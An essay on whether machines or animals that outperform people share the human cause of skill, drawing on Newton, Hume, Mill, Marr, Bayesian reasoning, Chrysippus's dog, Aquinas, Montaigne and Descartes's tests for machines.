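# Does Outperforming People Show the Same Cause of Skill? From Automata to the Turing Test

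## What the inference claims and how to test it

Animals and machines do some things better than skilled people can, and philosophers have argued since antiquity about what follows from that. Some concluded that anything that does the work of reason at least as well as a person must have reason too. Others replied that the animal or machine gets its results in some other way, and that its excellence may be a sign of this. The dispute began with animals, extended to clockwork figures and calculating engines, and now includes chess programs, neural networks and chatbots.

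A pocket calculator is a convenient first case because hardly anyone finds it mysterious. Aaryan Shukla holds the Guinness World Records title for *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)*. He worked out the ten products in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds in Dubai on 6 December 2024, or about fifteen and a half seconds each. An electronic calculator with a wide enough display shows each product a fraction of a second after someone presses the equals key. Its performance (what it observably does on the task, including how well, how fast and with what errors) is better than that of the fastest person on record. What does this show about its internal cause, the process inside it that produces the performance? The reasoning of the engineer who designed the calculator explains why the machine exists, but it isn't part of that process, because she isn't at work when someone presses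 the keys.

### Three claims

Someone who infers a humanlike cause from a better-than-human result may mean any of three things. The strongest claim is that only the human cause could produce the result. One could argue, for example, that people multiply correctly by reasoning and that nothing else could produce correct answers, so a calculator must reason. A single counterexample would refute a claim of this kind.

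A more modest claim is that the result makes the human cause more probable than it was before. Counterexamples do not refute this claim. Assessing it requires comparing how likely the result would be given the human cause with how likely it would be given rival causes.

People also claim that a greater result needs a greater cause. On this view, the calculator has either more of what Shukla has or something better. This claim is hard to reconcile with the other two, because something better than human reason could easily be something else.

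The psychologist Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, notes that whether a machine is "minded" is a separate question from how closely its processing resembles ours. A calculator might carry digits exactly as a child does and understand nothing, while a creature with a rich mental life might multiply by a method that no person has ever used. The cause may vary even among people. Shukla told Guinness World Records that he "cannot explain what happens inside my head", and his method may not be the one a schoolchild uses with pencil and paper. "The human cause" of a correct product must therefore be defined before anyone can say that a machine shares it. In what follows, it means the school method of long multiplication.

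### From like effects to like causes

The inference has a precedent in Newton's *Principia* (1687), whose second rule of reasoning is that we must "as far as possible, assign the same causes" to the same natural effects. Newton drew this rule from his first, which admits no more causes than are true and sufficient to explain the appearances, so it is a rule of economy against supposing two causes where one is enough. His examples were breathing in people and beasts, the fall of stones in Europe and America, the light of a kitchen fire and the sun, and the reflection of light by the earth and the planets.

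Newton became more cautious about the rule as he revised it. According to *Rule II*, an online comparison of successive editions, he wrote in 1687 that the causes "must be the same" and later added "so far as possible". His drafts from the 1710s include an exception for cases in which the phenomena clearly show some diversity, but he crossed it out in favour of the shorter phrase. That exception would have suited the calculator fairly well, since a device that never makes mistakes where people do seems to show such diversity.

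Hume stated the principle without any such qualification in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). His fourth rule is that the same cause always produces the same effect, and that the same effect "never arises but from the same cause". His fifth is that when several different objects produce the same effect, they must do so through some quality they share. In the next section, *Of the reason of animals*, he argued that because animals' outward actions resemble ours, what goes on inside them resembles what goes on inside us.

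If the fourth rule held exactly, it would seem to establish the strongest of the three claims, but this depends on what counts as the same effect. Hume's sixth rule traces any difference in the effects of two similar objects to the respect in which the objects differ. The calculator and the person both multiply correctly, which suggests a common cause by the fourth rule, but the calculator's much greater speed and lack of slips suggest a difference in cause by the sixth. So Hume's rules support a shared cause most strongly when a machine performs just as people do, mistakes included, because outperforming people is itself a difference in effect.

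Hume's seventh rule bears on the idea that greater results need greater causes. When an effect grows and shrinks along with something else, Hume allowed us to infer that each part of that thing causes a part of the effect. But he warned against drawing this conclusion from a few experiments. Warmth gives pleasure, and less warmth gives less pleasure, but beyond a certain degree more heat gives pain. Similarly, people who reason better may also multiply more accurately, but extending that relation to the calculator assumes that it holds far outside the range in which anyone has observed it, and in things built very differently. Descartes's clock, which keeps time better than a person can, is the classic reason to doubt this assumption.

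In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill denied Hume's fourth rule, arguing that an effect may arise sometimes from one cause and sometimes from another. Many causes produce motion, for example, and many produce death. In another of his examples, two great artists have only one circumstance of their upbringing in common. It does not follow that this circumstance made them great, because each could have become great in a different way. Mill had in mind the artists' histories, but the same reasoning applies to what happens inside the calculator.

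Mill's objection defeats the claim that *only* the human cause could produce the result, unless someone can show independently that the alternatives are impossible. It does not defeat the claim about probability. Mill also conceded that further analysis may uncover a common element in causes that first appear separate. An investigator might begin by listing the sun, friction, percussion, electricity and chemical action as separate causes of heat, but Mill reported the opinion of his day that the ultimate source of heat in friction, percussion and chemical action is the same. Under Hume's fifth rule, the investigator should look for such a common element. The number of causes an effect has seems to depend partly on how finely one describes them.

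### The same cause at one level and a different cause at another

Newton assigned the same cause to the light of a kitchen fire and the light of the sun. In one sense he was right, since both shine because they are hot. But their heat comes from different sources. The fire is hot because fuel is burning, and the sun is hot because atomic nuclei are fusing in its core, which nobody knew until the twentieth century.

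For things that process information, the standard way to separate such descriptions comes from the vision scientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), Marr compared a mathematical formula for filtering an image, a piece of retina that he believed roughly carries out the formula, and a silicon chip built to do the same. He wrote that the three are alike "at the most general level of description of their function". They have little in common below that level.

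Marr illustrated his three levels with a supermarket cash register. The top level is the task, meaning what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The register adds, and addition is right because of what we expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles should change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these requirements define addition. The middle level is the procedure, which includes a way of writing the numbers and the steps for getting from input to output, such as adding the right-hand digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds nine. The bottom level is the material that carries out the steps. Marr and Poggio had earlier counted four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, so little depends on there being exactly three.

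Marr observed that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same procedure as a cash register, though the child uses a brain and the register uses wires and transistors. He also noted that pocket calculators usually work directly in decimal digits, whereas general-purpose computers convert to binary, calculate, and convert back. So a calculator and a computer can be made of similar parts and give the same answer but use different procedures. The calculator's procedure may well be closer to the child's than to the computer's.

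At the level of the task, the calculator shares the child's cause of skill only in the sense that both get the right answers, as does anything that multiplies correctly. At the level of the material, it does not share the cause, however skilled it is. Whether it shares the cause at the middle level, that of the procedure, has to be investigated. Later writers call sameness at this level strong equivalence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give a related reason for concentrating on the procedure. If the definition of an ability includes the physical material that carries it out in people, then silicon machines lack the ability by definition, and no experiment could bear on the question.

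Cognitive scientists also distinguish performance from competence, the underlying capacity that a performance may reveal or hide. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a knowledgeable student who panics performs badly despite having it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the distinction to guard against both reading human tendencies into a machine too readily and dismissing a capacity because the machine does not exercise it in a human way.

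A machine can be competent at a task without using the human procedure, so showing that it works differently from people is not enough to show that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a language model that has learned a general method of addition unlike the one people use. They count it as competent because its method handles new cases. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums would not be competent, since it could not work out a sum missing from the table.

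### A thousand correct answers

The claim about probability needs a way of weighing evidence, and Bayes's theorem supplies one. Let E be the evidence, and let H and K be two rival hypotheses about what produced it. In its odds form the theorem reads:

P(H | E) / P(K | E) = [P(H) / P(K)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | K)]

The left side is the odds of H against K after seeing the evidence. The first factor on the right is the odds before seeing it. The second is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if K is true. The evidence favours H if this ratio is above 1 and K if it is below 1, regardless of how impressive the evidence looks.

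Suppose someone sends a thousand long multiplications down a wire, without being able to see what is at the other end, and every answer comes back correct. Hypothesis H is that a person is there, using the school method unaided and without checking. Hypothesis K is that a different, highly reliable process is there. Assume that a person errs in 1 per cent of long multiplications and that each error is independent of the others.

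Under H the probability of that record is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, and under K it is nearly 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 to 23,000 against the person, so the excellence of the record is evidence against a human cause. An observer who began by thinking a person a thousand times more probable than the other process should end by thinking the other process about 23 times more probable.

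The observer's mind changes gradually. Ten correct answers have a probability of about 0.90 under H and barely move the odds. A hundred have a probability of about 0.37, and the observer reaches even odds only after about 690 correct answers. A mistake would move the odds much more, in the other direction. If the rival process errs once in a million multiplications, a single wrong answer favours the person by 10,000 to 1.

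The result depends on K being reliable. If we replaced K with a device that emits random digits, a single correct product of two eight-digit numbers would be overwhelming evidence that the person produced it. Correct answers are good evidence of human reasoning when the only alternative is chance, so the modest claim is true in that case. They become poor evidence once the alternatives include something else that multiplies reliably. People who knew of no such thing would naturally and reasonably have found the inference compelling.

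A third hypothesis, L, is that the thing on the wire uses the school method without making slips. If L is possible, we can't quickly conclude that the thing works in an unhuman way, because L need not involve a machine. A person who does every multiplication twice, and starts again whenever the two answers disagree, lets an error through only when both attempts give the same wrong answer. On the invented figures, that happens at most about once in ten thousand times, and the chance of a thousand correct answers rises to at least about 0.9.

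If the slips disappear altogether, L predicts the perfect record just as well as K does, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the odds stay where they started. No number of further correct answers would change this, so telling K from L takes a different kind of evidence. Mill had argued similarly, without the arithmetic, that adding instances of the same kind adds nothing to the evidence, and that a single instance that rules out a rival circumstance is worth more than any number of them.

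Timing is one source of evidence about how a device multiplies. The school method needs 16 single-digit products for two four-digit numbers and 64 for two eight-digit numbers, so a device that works through them one after another should take roughly four times as long on the larger problem. A device that looks up stored answers might take about the same time on both. How the time changes across problems is better evidence of procedure than speed alone, which depends heavily on the device's material. But this pattern can also mislead, because a device that forms all 64 products at once may show no such slowing even if it follows the school method in every other respect.

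Errors are another source of evidence, and often a better one. Marr wrote that different procedures "tend to fail in radically different ways" when they reach their limits or lack information they need. He had applied this idea to his own work. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed a procedure for matching the images from the two eyes, but experiments on what people see showed that the brain does not use it. Evidence of the same kind favoured their second procedure. Both procedures solved the same task, so the theory of the task did not have to change.

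A flawless multiplier makes no errors to study until it gets problems that are too big for it. A calculator whose display is too short for the product may show the leading digits and lose the last ones. A person interrupted partway through the final addition has the last digits but not the leading ones. These results could differ even if the procedure was the same, because the calculator may also have worked from right to left before its display cut off the product. Firestone makes the general point that people and machines with similar competence can perform differently because they work under different constraints.

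The remaining test is to look inside the machine. This can mislead too, since, as Millière and Rathkopf point out, an investigator can find a humanlike feature in a neural network that contributes little to what the network does. A remedy is Mill's Method of Difference, which compares two cases that differ only in whether one circumstance is present. Suppose an engineer disables a part of the multiplier that seems to store the carried digits. If 12 × 13, which needs no carrying, still comes out as 156, but products that need carrying are wrong by exactly the amounts that should have been carried, then carrying was part of the cause.

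## The argument that better work shows better reason: antiquity to Montaigne

In the second book of his *Physics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle reported that some people wondered whether spiders, ants and similar creatures work by intelligence or by something else. He thought they make things for a purpose, but without art, inquiry or deliberation, so he took well-ordered work as a sign of purpose but not of thought. In his view, a swallow builds its nest for the sake of something, and so does a plant when it grows leaves to shade its fruit.

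### The dog at the crossroads

The most famous animal in the dispute is a hunting dog that ancient writers trace to Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher and logician of the third century BC. The dog is chasing its quarry when it comes to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and rushes down the third without sniffing. Chrysippus's own account has not survived. One of the main sources is Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who wrote around AD 200, and Aberdein, in *Logic for Dogs*, quotes his version, in which the dog "in effect reasons" as follows:

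1. The animal went this way, that way or the other way.
2. It did not go this way.
3. It did not go that way.
4. Therefore it went the other way.

Logicians call this a disjunctive syllogism. The dog gets the second and third lines from smell, but it must get the first and last some other way, if it has them at all.

Chrysippus probably did not mean to prove that dogs are rational, since the Stoics denied reason to animals. Floridi, in *Scepticism, Animal Rationality and the Fortune of Chrysippus' Dog*, suggests he wanted a vivid example of a form of argument. Sextus turned the example against the Stoics, because if a dog can do logic, it is harder for people to claim that their view of the world has special authority. Porphyry, in the third century, complained that the Stoics could not deny reason to animals while describing a dog that draws a conclusion from a complex disjunction.

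Others thought that the dog did not need logic. A speaker in Plutarch's dialogue *De sollertia animalium* (translated 1957) calls the logicians' testimonial to the dog "both false and fraudulent", because, he says, the dog can find out where the quarry went from tracks and scent alone. In 1615, scholars at Cambridge debated before King James I whether dogs could make syllogisms. Matthew Wren said that the dog simply followed the scent, but the king sided with those who thought it used logic.

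The story seems to favour reasoning because the dog does not sniff at the third road, but the dog may not need to lower its nose to smell what is there. Coleridge, whom Aberdein quotes, supposed that the breeze had carried the scent to it. Some ancient versions seem designed to exclude this possibility. In Aelian's, the dog comes to a ditch, considers left and right, and leaps straight across. Aberdein replies that such obstacles do not rule out smell, since crossing a stream does not put a scent hound off the trail.

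Philo of Alexandria, in the first century AD, explained the dog's behavior without relying on any scent from the third road. He held that the dog has a natural capacity for searching, and that the onlooker describes the search as a syllogism. He observed that people look for things all the time and seldom use a syllogism to find them. A dog that habitually tried each opening in turn, and ran as soon as only one remained, would do exactly what Chrysippus described.

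The story therefore fits at least three internal causes: reasoning by elimination, scent from the third road, and a habit of searching. A huntsman could test for scent by carrying the hare away at the junction, so that none of the roads smelled of it. A dog that relied on scent would have nothing to follow, but a dog that reasoned or searched by habit would still run down the third road. To distinguish reasoning from habit, he might let the dog watch him shut a gate across one road before the hare arrived. A dog that reasoned could rule out that road without sniffing at it, whereas a dog with a habit of sniffing at each opening would still sniff there.

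The dog's ease in solving its problem did not settle whether it had reason either. Basil of Caesarea, a fourth-century bishop, remarked that the wise may spend a lifetime on the combinations of syllogisms, while dogs solve such problems naturally. He admired the dog for this but still denied that it had reason.

### Aquinas on clocks and swallows

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas discussed the dog as an objection to his own view that animals do not choose. *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals*, an article in his *Summa Theologiae*, opens with three arguments that they do. One cites the sagacity of bees, spiders and dogs, and describes the hound at the crossroads. Aquinas states this argument in order to answer it, so Oelze (2018), in *Animal Rationality*, is right that Floridi misreads him as agreeing that the dog can choose. Aquinas's answer contains two separate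 arguments.

Aquinas held that when reason moves a thing, its movement shows the order of that reason even if the thing has no reason of its own. An arrow flies straight at the target as though it could steer itself, but the reason belongs to the archer. Similarly, a clock's movement shows the reason of the person who made it. Aquinas thought that natural things are related to God's art as artificial things are to ours, so the sagacity in an animal's work comes from God, who gave the animal an inclination to act in an orderly way.

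The arrow and the clock show that a thing can do orderly work without having reason inside it, but they do not show what is inside the dog. In Aquinas's view God made people too, and people still reason. A maker who wanted dogs to catch hares could have given them keen noses, fixed habits or the power to draw conclusions. Aquinas rules out the last of these with a further doctrine about souls, which holds that animals have only sensitive appetite, directed by nature to one particular thing, whereas the human will can settle on any of several goods. The dog's behavior at the crossroads does not establish this doctrine.

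The comparison is also weaker for the dog than for the arrow. An archer aims each arrow, and a clock runs by itself but does not respond to its surroundings. A dog goes left or right depending on what it smells. Oelze stresses that Aquinas allowed for this difference and did not think of animals as soulless machines. On his reading, the dog uses a fairly complex cognitive process that falls short of reasoning. Oelze's modern parallel is the calculator, which is usually much faster than we are but gets its ability from an engineer.

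Aquinas's other argument relies on the uniformity of animal behavior and does not need a maker. He ends the article by saying that animals clearly do not reason or choose, because all that share one nature "invariably act in the same way". In the *Summa contra Gentiles*, published in English as *Of God and His Creatures*, he gives examples: every swallow makes its nest alike, and every spider its web. He seems to think that a creature with a choice could do more than one thing, so a species of choosers would show some variety. If naturalists found that swallows build in several local styles, that would undermine this argument but not the comparison with clocks.

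Animals' behaviour varies in some ways, and medieval philosophers disagreed about what this shows. In the fourteenth century Gregory of Rimini argued that when the same animal changes its response to the same piece of bread, only a change of judgement can explain it. Adam Wodeham thought the change could be explained without judgement, since people also do many things without deliberating, such as scratching an itch. On his view, an animal could behave differently from one hour to the next, or differently from its neighbour, without choosing to.

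Uniformity is weak evidence against reason when a problem has only one right answer. A hundred competent people who multiply 12 by 13 will nearly all get 156. Aquinas's argument is stronger for tasks with many good solutions, such as building a house. People in one village may build houses in several ways, but swallows, as far as he could see, all built their nests the same way. The hound at the crossroads is an awkward case for him, because hounds that all search the same way will still take different roads, depending on where the scent is missing.

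John Duns Scotus, a generation after Aquinas, gave an example that bears more directly on the inference from like effects. A person at a fork may reason that the shorter path will get her there sooner, that this path is shorter, and that she should take it. A dog may take the same path from appetite alone. Oelze considers the objection that people might also choose by a kind of instinct, and suggests Scotus could reply that people can notice themselves reasoning. But introspection cannot show us whether the dog reasons. Gregory held that people cannot fully know what kind of cognition animals have, and can only argue from what they observe to what is probable.

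### Montaigne's argument from excellence

Plutarch had already made an animal's lack of teaching count in its favour. In his comic dialogue *Bruta animalia ratione uti* (translated 1957), Gryllus, a man whom the enchantress Circe has turned into a pig, refuses Odysseus's offer to change him back. He gets Odysseus to admit that the land of the Cyclopes, which bears crops without ploughing, is better than Ithaca, which yields little after much toil. By the same standard, Gryllus says, the souls of beasts are better than human souls, because they produce courage and temperance without instruction. Plutarch may not have thought that animals reason just as people do. Horky, in *The Spectrum of Animal Rationality in Plutarch*, argues that he recognised a range of rational functions in different kinds of animals.

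Montaigne, in *Apology for Raymond Sebond* (1580), borrowed many of Plutarch's animals for an attack on human presumption, which he called "our natural and original disease". People set themselves beside God, he complained, and hand out abilities to the other animals as they see fit, without knowing what goes on inside them. He pointed to the well-ordered society of bees, the swallow's choice of a site for its nest, and the spider's use of one sort of knot here and another there. In Charles Cotton's seventeenth-century translation, his argument runs roughly as follows:

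1. Many works of animals excel anything that people can make.
2. People's own works are rougher, yet people put all their faculties into them.
3. We ought "from like effects to conclude like faculties, and from greater effects greater faculties".
4. Therefore animals reason and work in the same ways as we do, or in other ways that are better.

A convenient name for this is the argument from excellence: whatever equals or surpasses the work of reason must have reason, or something better.

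The second premise measures the difficulty of a task by the effort it takes us. A person would need great patience and skill to weave a spider's web by hand, but a spider has silk glands and legs that suit the work, so it may need much less of both. Even if people use all their faculties on a task, the task may not require them all.

The third premise makes one claim about like effects and another about greater effects. The first anticipates the causal rules of Newton and Hume, and Mill's point that one effect can have several causes counts against it too. The second fits some of Montaigne's own examples badly. The cramp-fish, or electric ray, can numb a fisherman's hand through a net, which is more than any person can do by touch. But it does this with an electric discharge, whose strength does not measure the fish's reason. Montaigne also said that the fish knows its power and buries itself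 in the mud to use it on passing prey. That behaviour is better evidence of intelligence, but it is not obviously better than human hunting.

Montaigne concedes that animals' skill may have a different cause from ours when he adds "or that they have others that are better" to his conclusion. He seems to have meant this, because he wrote later in the essay that animals' greater effects suggest "some more excellent faculty in them unknown to us". He also wrote that we can guess something from the qualities animals share with us, but do not know what to make of those peculiar to them. If he is right, the works in which animals most surpass us are poor evidence that they reason as we do.

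The concession did not weaken Montaigne's case against presumption. His opponents held that animals do by "natural and forced inclination" what people do by choice, which Oelze identifies as Aquinas's view. Montaigne replied that if animals work by reason, then reason does not belong to us alone, and that if nature guides them, then it has favoured them, because it is more honourable to have so reliable a guide than to depend on our own uncertain choices. But this last step assumes that a faculty better for making nests or webs is better altogether. Descartes later answered Montaigne by pointing to the many things that animals do badly.

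Montaigne also had evidence against the claim that all members of a species act alike. He cited Aristotle's opinion that nightingales teach their young to sing. He added that caged birds that have not had time to learn from their parents sing less gracefully, and that even wild birds differ in how well they sing. This is a fair reply to Aquinas's premise about uniformity, though a bird could learn its song without choosing it.

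### The fox on the ice

Montaigne wrote that the people of Thrace send a fox ahead of them when they want to cross a frozen river. The fox puts its ear to the ice and goes forward or turns back depending on how near the water sounds. Montaigne believed that the same thoughts pass through its head as would through ours: what makes a noise is moving, what is moving is not frozen, what is not frozen is liquid, and what is liquid gives way. He dismissed the idea that sharp hearing alone could explain the fox's behaviour.

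He took both the story and the chain of reasoning from Plutarch, whose speaker tells the story just before he turns to Chrysippus's dog. The speaker insists that the fox reasons but that the dog at the crossroads only smells. The distinction has some merit, because a scent leads to the hare itself, whereas something in the fox must connect the sound of water with thin ice. But that connection need not be a series of thoughts. A fox that had once fallen through the ice might shrink from the sound of water close by, and another might have been born with the same aversion.

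The chain of reasoning also leaves out the thickness of the ice, which matters most to the fox. Water runs under the ice of many rivers that are safe to cross, so concluding that there is liquid below tells the fox little about whether to cross. Its only clue to the thickness in the story is how near the water sounds. An aversion that grew stronger as the sound came closer would explain when the fox turns back. The four statements about noise, motion, freezing and liquid would explain this only if the fox also judged the distance.

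Different evidence could help decide between the explanations. Suppose the water sounds close, but the fox has just watched a loaded cart cross safely at the same spot. A fox reasoning about the strength of the ice could take the cart into account and cross, while one merely avoiding the noise would stay on the bank. The Thracians had no reason to try this, since either kind of fox would serve them equally well on an ordinary crossing.

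### How literally to take Montaigne

Montaigne wrote as if he were sure of the fox's thoughts, yet he began by asking how anyone could know the "secret and internal motions of animals". Floridi reads his use of Chrysippus's dog as a moral lesson to remind people of their limits and teach them modesty. Aberdein groups Montaigne with Sextus and Porphyry, who credited the dog with logic to lower people's opinion of their own reason. If this is right, Montaigne could make his point without proving that foxes reason, as long as proud people could not show that foxes don't.

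Collins, in *What Does It Mean to be Human, and Not Animal* (2018), takes Montaigne more literally, as denying that language or reason divides people from animals. He argues that much of the essay's force comes from rhetorical questions, long lists and anecdotes, which hurry readers past the arguments before they can examine them. He adds that Montaigne's position seems to refute itself, because writing so skilfully takes abilities that animals lack. This objection works against the claim that there is no difference at all, but Montaigne allowed for "several orders and degrees" within a single nature, and Collins himself grants that the difference in language may be one of degree.

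The quality of the evidence is a more serious problem for a literal reading. Montaigne reported that a small fish was said to have stopped Antony's galley during a sea battle, and that elephants meditate facing the sunrise. He gave these stories alongside things he had seen himself, such as dogs that led the blind leaving a smooth path for a worse one to keep their masters away from a ditch. He wondered how a dog could know that a gap wide enough for itself was too narrow for a man.

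## Descartes's reply and its critics, 1637–1748

René Descartes answered Montaigne in Part V of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He agreed that animals do many things better than people, but denied that they do them by reason. He thought an animal was a machine made by God, far more intricate than anything a person could build, and that the arrangement of its parts explained everything it did, just as weights and wheels explain a clock's movements.

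Most earlier philosophers had also denied that animals have reason. Hatfield, in *Animals*, explains that Aristotle and his medieval followers still gave them a lower kind of soul, which accounted for sensation and movement. Descartes rejected this lower soul. He divided the world into matter, which has only shape, size, position and motion, and minds, which think. He counted feeling as a kind of thought, so the dispute about animals' skill became a dispute about whether they feel anything. On his view, an animal without a mind could feel no pain, although it might cry out and run away as a person in pain does.

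### Two tests for a machine in human shape

Descartes thought that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and shape of a monkey from a real monkey, but that two tests would expose a machine that looked and moved like a person.

One test is language, because Descartes could not conceive of a machine that arranged words in different ways to give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest people can. He could imagine a machine that uttered words, and even words that suited what someone did to it. It might ask what you wanted if you touched it in one place, and cry out that you were hurting it if you touched it in another.

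Descartes's other test is whether a machine can act well in all the circumstances of life. He held that a machine might do some things as well as a person or better, but would inevitably fail at others. He called reason "a universal instrument", meaning that the same power serves in every kind of situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. A machine that acted well in all circumstances would need an enormous number of these arrangements, and he thought it impossible for all practical purposes to fit enough of them into one machine.

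If situations can differ in just twenty respects, each either present or absent, there are more than a million possible situations, and one more respect doubles the total. But a machine probably does not need a separate arrangement of parts for each. A calculator does not have one part for 12 × 13 and another for 12 × 14, and it uses the same carrying mechanism for every product that requires carrying. Descartes could reply that all multiplication is one kind of action. He would then need a reason to think that no single mechanism could produce different kinds of action, and the *Discourse* does not give one.

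A machine also need not contain all its arrangements from the start. In a letter of 1630, Descartes reckoned that a dog whipped five or six times to the sound of a violin would howl and run away when it next heard the music. He regarded this change in the dog as purely mechanical, so he already had an example of a machine that acquires a new response from experience.

Commentators usually take passing the tests to show reason and failing them to show its absence. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, argues that Descartes meant them only to unmask machines. On this reading, God could build a machine that behaved like a person in every respect, and it would pass without having reason. Newman compares the tests to Turing's imitation game, but notes that Turing wanted to detect thinking, whereas Descartes wanted to detect its absence. Newman's reading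 fits Descartes's cautious phrase "for all practical purposes", but fits less well with his letters, in one of which he calls speech the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body.

### The clock and the argument from unevenness

Near the end of Part V, Descartes turned to the animals that surpass us. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Many animals show more ingenuity than we do in some of their actions.
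2. If this ingenuity came from a mind, they would have more of it than any of us and would do better than us in everything.
3. The same animals show no ingenuity at all in many other actions.
4. Therefore they have no mind, and nature acts in them according to the arrangement of their organs.

Descartes added that a clock, made only of wheels and springs, measures time more accurately than we can with all our wisdom. This reply to Montaigne may be called the argument from unevenness, because it relies on the contrast between what an animal does well and what it does badly.

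The clock example supports only part of Descartes's conclusion. If a clock keeps time better than a person without having a mind, then a thing can do excellent work without one. The clockmaker's intelligence does not undermine this point, just as the engineer's did not in the case of the calculator. But the example does not show that swallows have no mind. To show that, Descartes needed the claim that a mind that excelled at one thing would excel at everything.

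The French wording of that claim does not make clear what the animals would have more of. Most translators take it to be mind, but Newman finds it hard to see what it would mean to have more mind than someone, and takes it to be ingenuity. On either reading, Descartes infers general superiority from superiority at one task.

Descartes had considered a different argument much earlier. Cohen (1936), in *Descartes and Henry More on the Beast-Machine*, quotes a note he wrote at twenty-three, saying that the perfection of some animal actions makes us suspect that animals lack free will. This suspicion rests on the perfection alone and doesn't require the animals to fail at anything else. The argument resembles the case of the thousand correct multiplications, where a flawless record was evidence against a person having worked unaided, and it has the same limit, since a very careful reasoner might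 also make no mistakes.

Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest and follower of Descartes, developed this idea in his *Search after Truth* (1674–5). Strickland (2013), in *God's creatures?*, reconstructs his reasoning. Regular behaviour is a sign of intelligence, and animals behave more regularly than people do. If the intelligence were in the animals, the smallest of them would be more intelligent than the cleverest person, which Malebranche thought absurd. He concluded that the intelligence must belong to God, who built them.

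Like Montaigne, Malebranche measures an animal's intelligence by the regularity of its behaviour, a measure that the example of the clock should have discredited. His argument leads to an absurd result only if we accept this measure. Someone who thinks that a bee has a little intelligence, and that its regularity comes mostly from its body, can reject the measure and avoid the absurdity.

### Sleepwalkers, sponges and probability

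Appalachian State University's *Descartes on the significance of language* reproduces a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle in which Descartes disagreed with Montaigne by name. He claimed that animals imitate or surpass us only in actions that our thoughts do not guide. He wrote that we often walk and eat without thinking, and that when we fall, we put out our hands to protect our heads even if we have resolved not to. He had also heard that sleepwalkers sometimes swim across streams in which they would drown if awake.

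These examples strengthen his case because they concern people, who certainly can reason. They suggest that people still do some things without reasoning, and perhaps do them better that way. Thomas (2022), in *Descartes and his critics on passions and animals*, argues that Descartes relied here on Montaigne's own principle that like effects have like causes. The two men disagreed about which human actions the animals' actions are like, and the principle cannot settle that. Montaigne compared animals' works with things that people make using all their faculties, while Descartes compared them with what people do in their sleep.

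Gabriel Daniel, a later critic, doubted that our own animal impulses are as mechanical as Descartes supposed. He argued that if they were only movements in the body, a person who resists an impulse should feel her will struggling against her body, but she seems instead to be divided within her own mind. Thomas finds this objection powerful when combined with David Boullier's view that followers of Descartes could explain the experience only by adding speculative assumptions.

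Antoine Arnauld, a theologian who commented on Descartes's *Meditations*, found it incredible that light reflected from a wolf into a sheep's eyes could make the sheep flee without a soul. His doubt matters because the argument from unevenness requires that a mechanical explanation be possible. If no machine could do what the sheep does, the sheep's failures at other tasks would not show that it is one. Descartes described a mechanism in which the light moves fibres in the nerves and these direct fluid into the muscles, but he never finished the treatise on animals that was to supply the details.

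The letter to Newcastle also describes unevenness within a single task. Dogs and cats scratch the earth as if to bury their excrement, Descartes wrote, but they hardly ever bury it. This is better evidence than a dog's inability to do something unrelated, because an animal that scratched in order to cover something should notice that it was still uncovered. Even so, the failure shows only that the dog does not scratch for that purpose, and leaves open what else it can think about.

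Descartes did not claim to have proved that animals lack thought. He conceded to Newcastle that one might conjecture that animals have some less perfect kind of thought, since their organs resemble ours. But he replied that they would then have immortal souls. He considered this "unlikely" because there was no reason to believe it of some animals and not of all, and oysters and sponges were too imperfect for it to be credible. He assumed that whatever thinks is immortal, and that nobody could reasonably draw a line between a dog and a sponge.

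Henry More, a Cambridge philosopher who otherwise admired Descartes, called the doctrine murderous. In a letter of December 1648, which Cohen translates, he asked why a hungry dog that has snatched food would creep away with its head lowered unless it knows it has done wrong. Descartes replied in February 1649, in a letter included in his *Correspondence*. He was certain that nobody can prove that animals think, but he did not believe anyone could prove that they don't, because the human mind cannot reach into their hearts. He therefore asked which view was more probable.

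Descartes could find only one argument that animals think, which was that their eyes, ears and tongues are like ours, so their sensations probably are too. On the other side, he argued that worms and caterpillars are more likely to move like machines than to have immortal souls. He also argued that since people can build automata that move without thought, nature can presumably build better ones. His main argument was that no animal had ever used real speech, by which he meant words or gestures that express a thought and not merely an impulse such as hunger or fear.

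In an earlier letter, from 1638, Descartes had tried to show how much such judgements depend on what a person is used to. He imagined a man who had never seen an animal but had spent his life building automata shaped like people, horses and dogs, and had learned to tell the false people from the real ones by the two tests. Descartes argued that this man, on first meeting real animals, would take them for automata made by nature. He probably would, but Descartes had given him an upbringing in which every moving thing he knew, other than people, was a machine that he or his colleagues had built. Someone who had grown up with people and had never seen a machine would probably make the opposite guess. The story shows that our ordinary belief in animal minds partly reflects the alternatives we know of, and so does the man's disbelief.

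### Why gaps do not prove the absence of a mind

The claim that a mind good at one thing would be good at everything is false of people. A brilliant chess player may be a hopeless cook, and nobody concludes that she plays chess without thinking. Descartes himself rejected a very similar claim in a 1641 letter to his friend Marin Mersenne. He said the axiom that whatever can do the greater can do the lesser holds only when both are operations of the same general kind, or use the same power. He wrote that nobody doubts that someone who could not make a lantern might make a good speech.

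Descartes could answer that the gaps in animals' abilities are different in kind. The orator who cannot make a lantern can look at one, ask questions and make a clumsy attempt. Animals, he wrote in the letter of 1638, "fail more disastrously than the greatest fools" at many things they would have to do to imitate us. This suggests a more modest premise, that a creature that does one difficult thing by reasoning will usually show *some* reasoning elsewhere. It does not have to excel elsewhere, so the chess player, who can at least follow a recipe, no longer counts against the argument.

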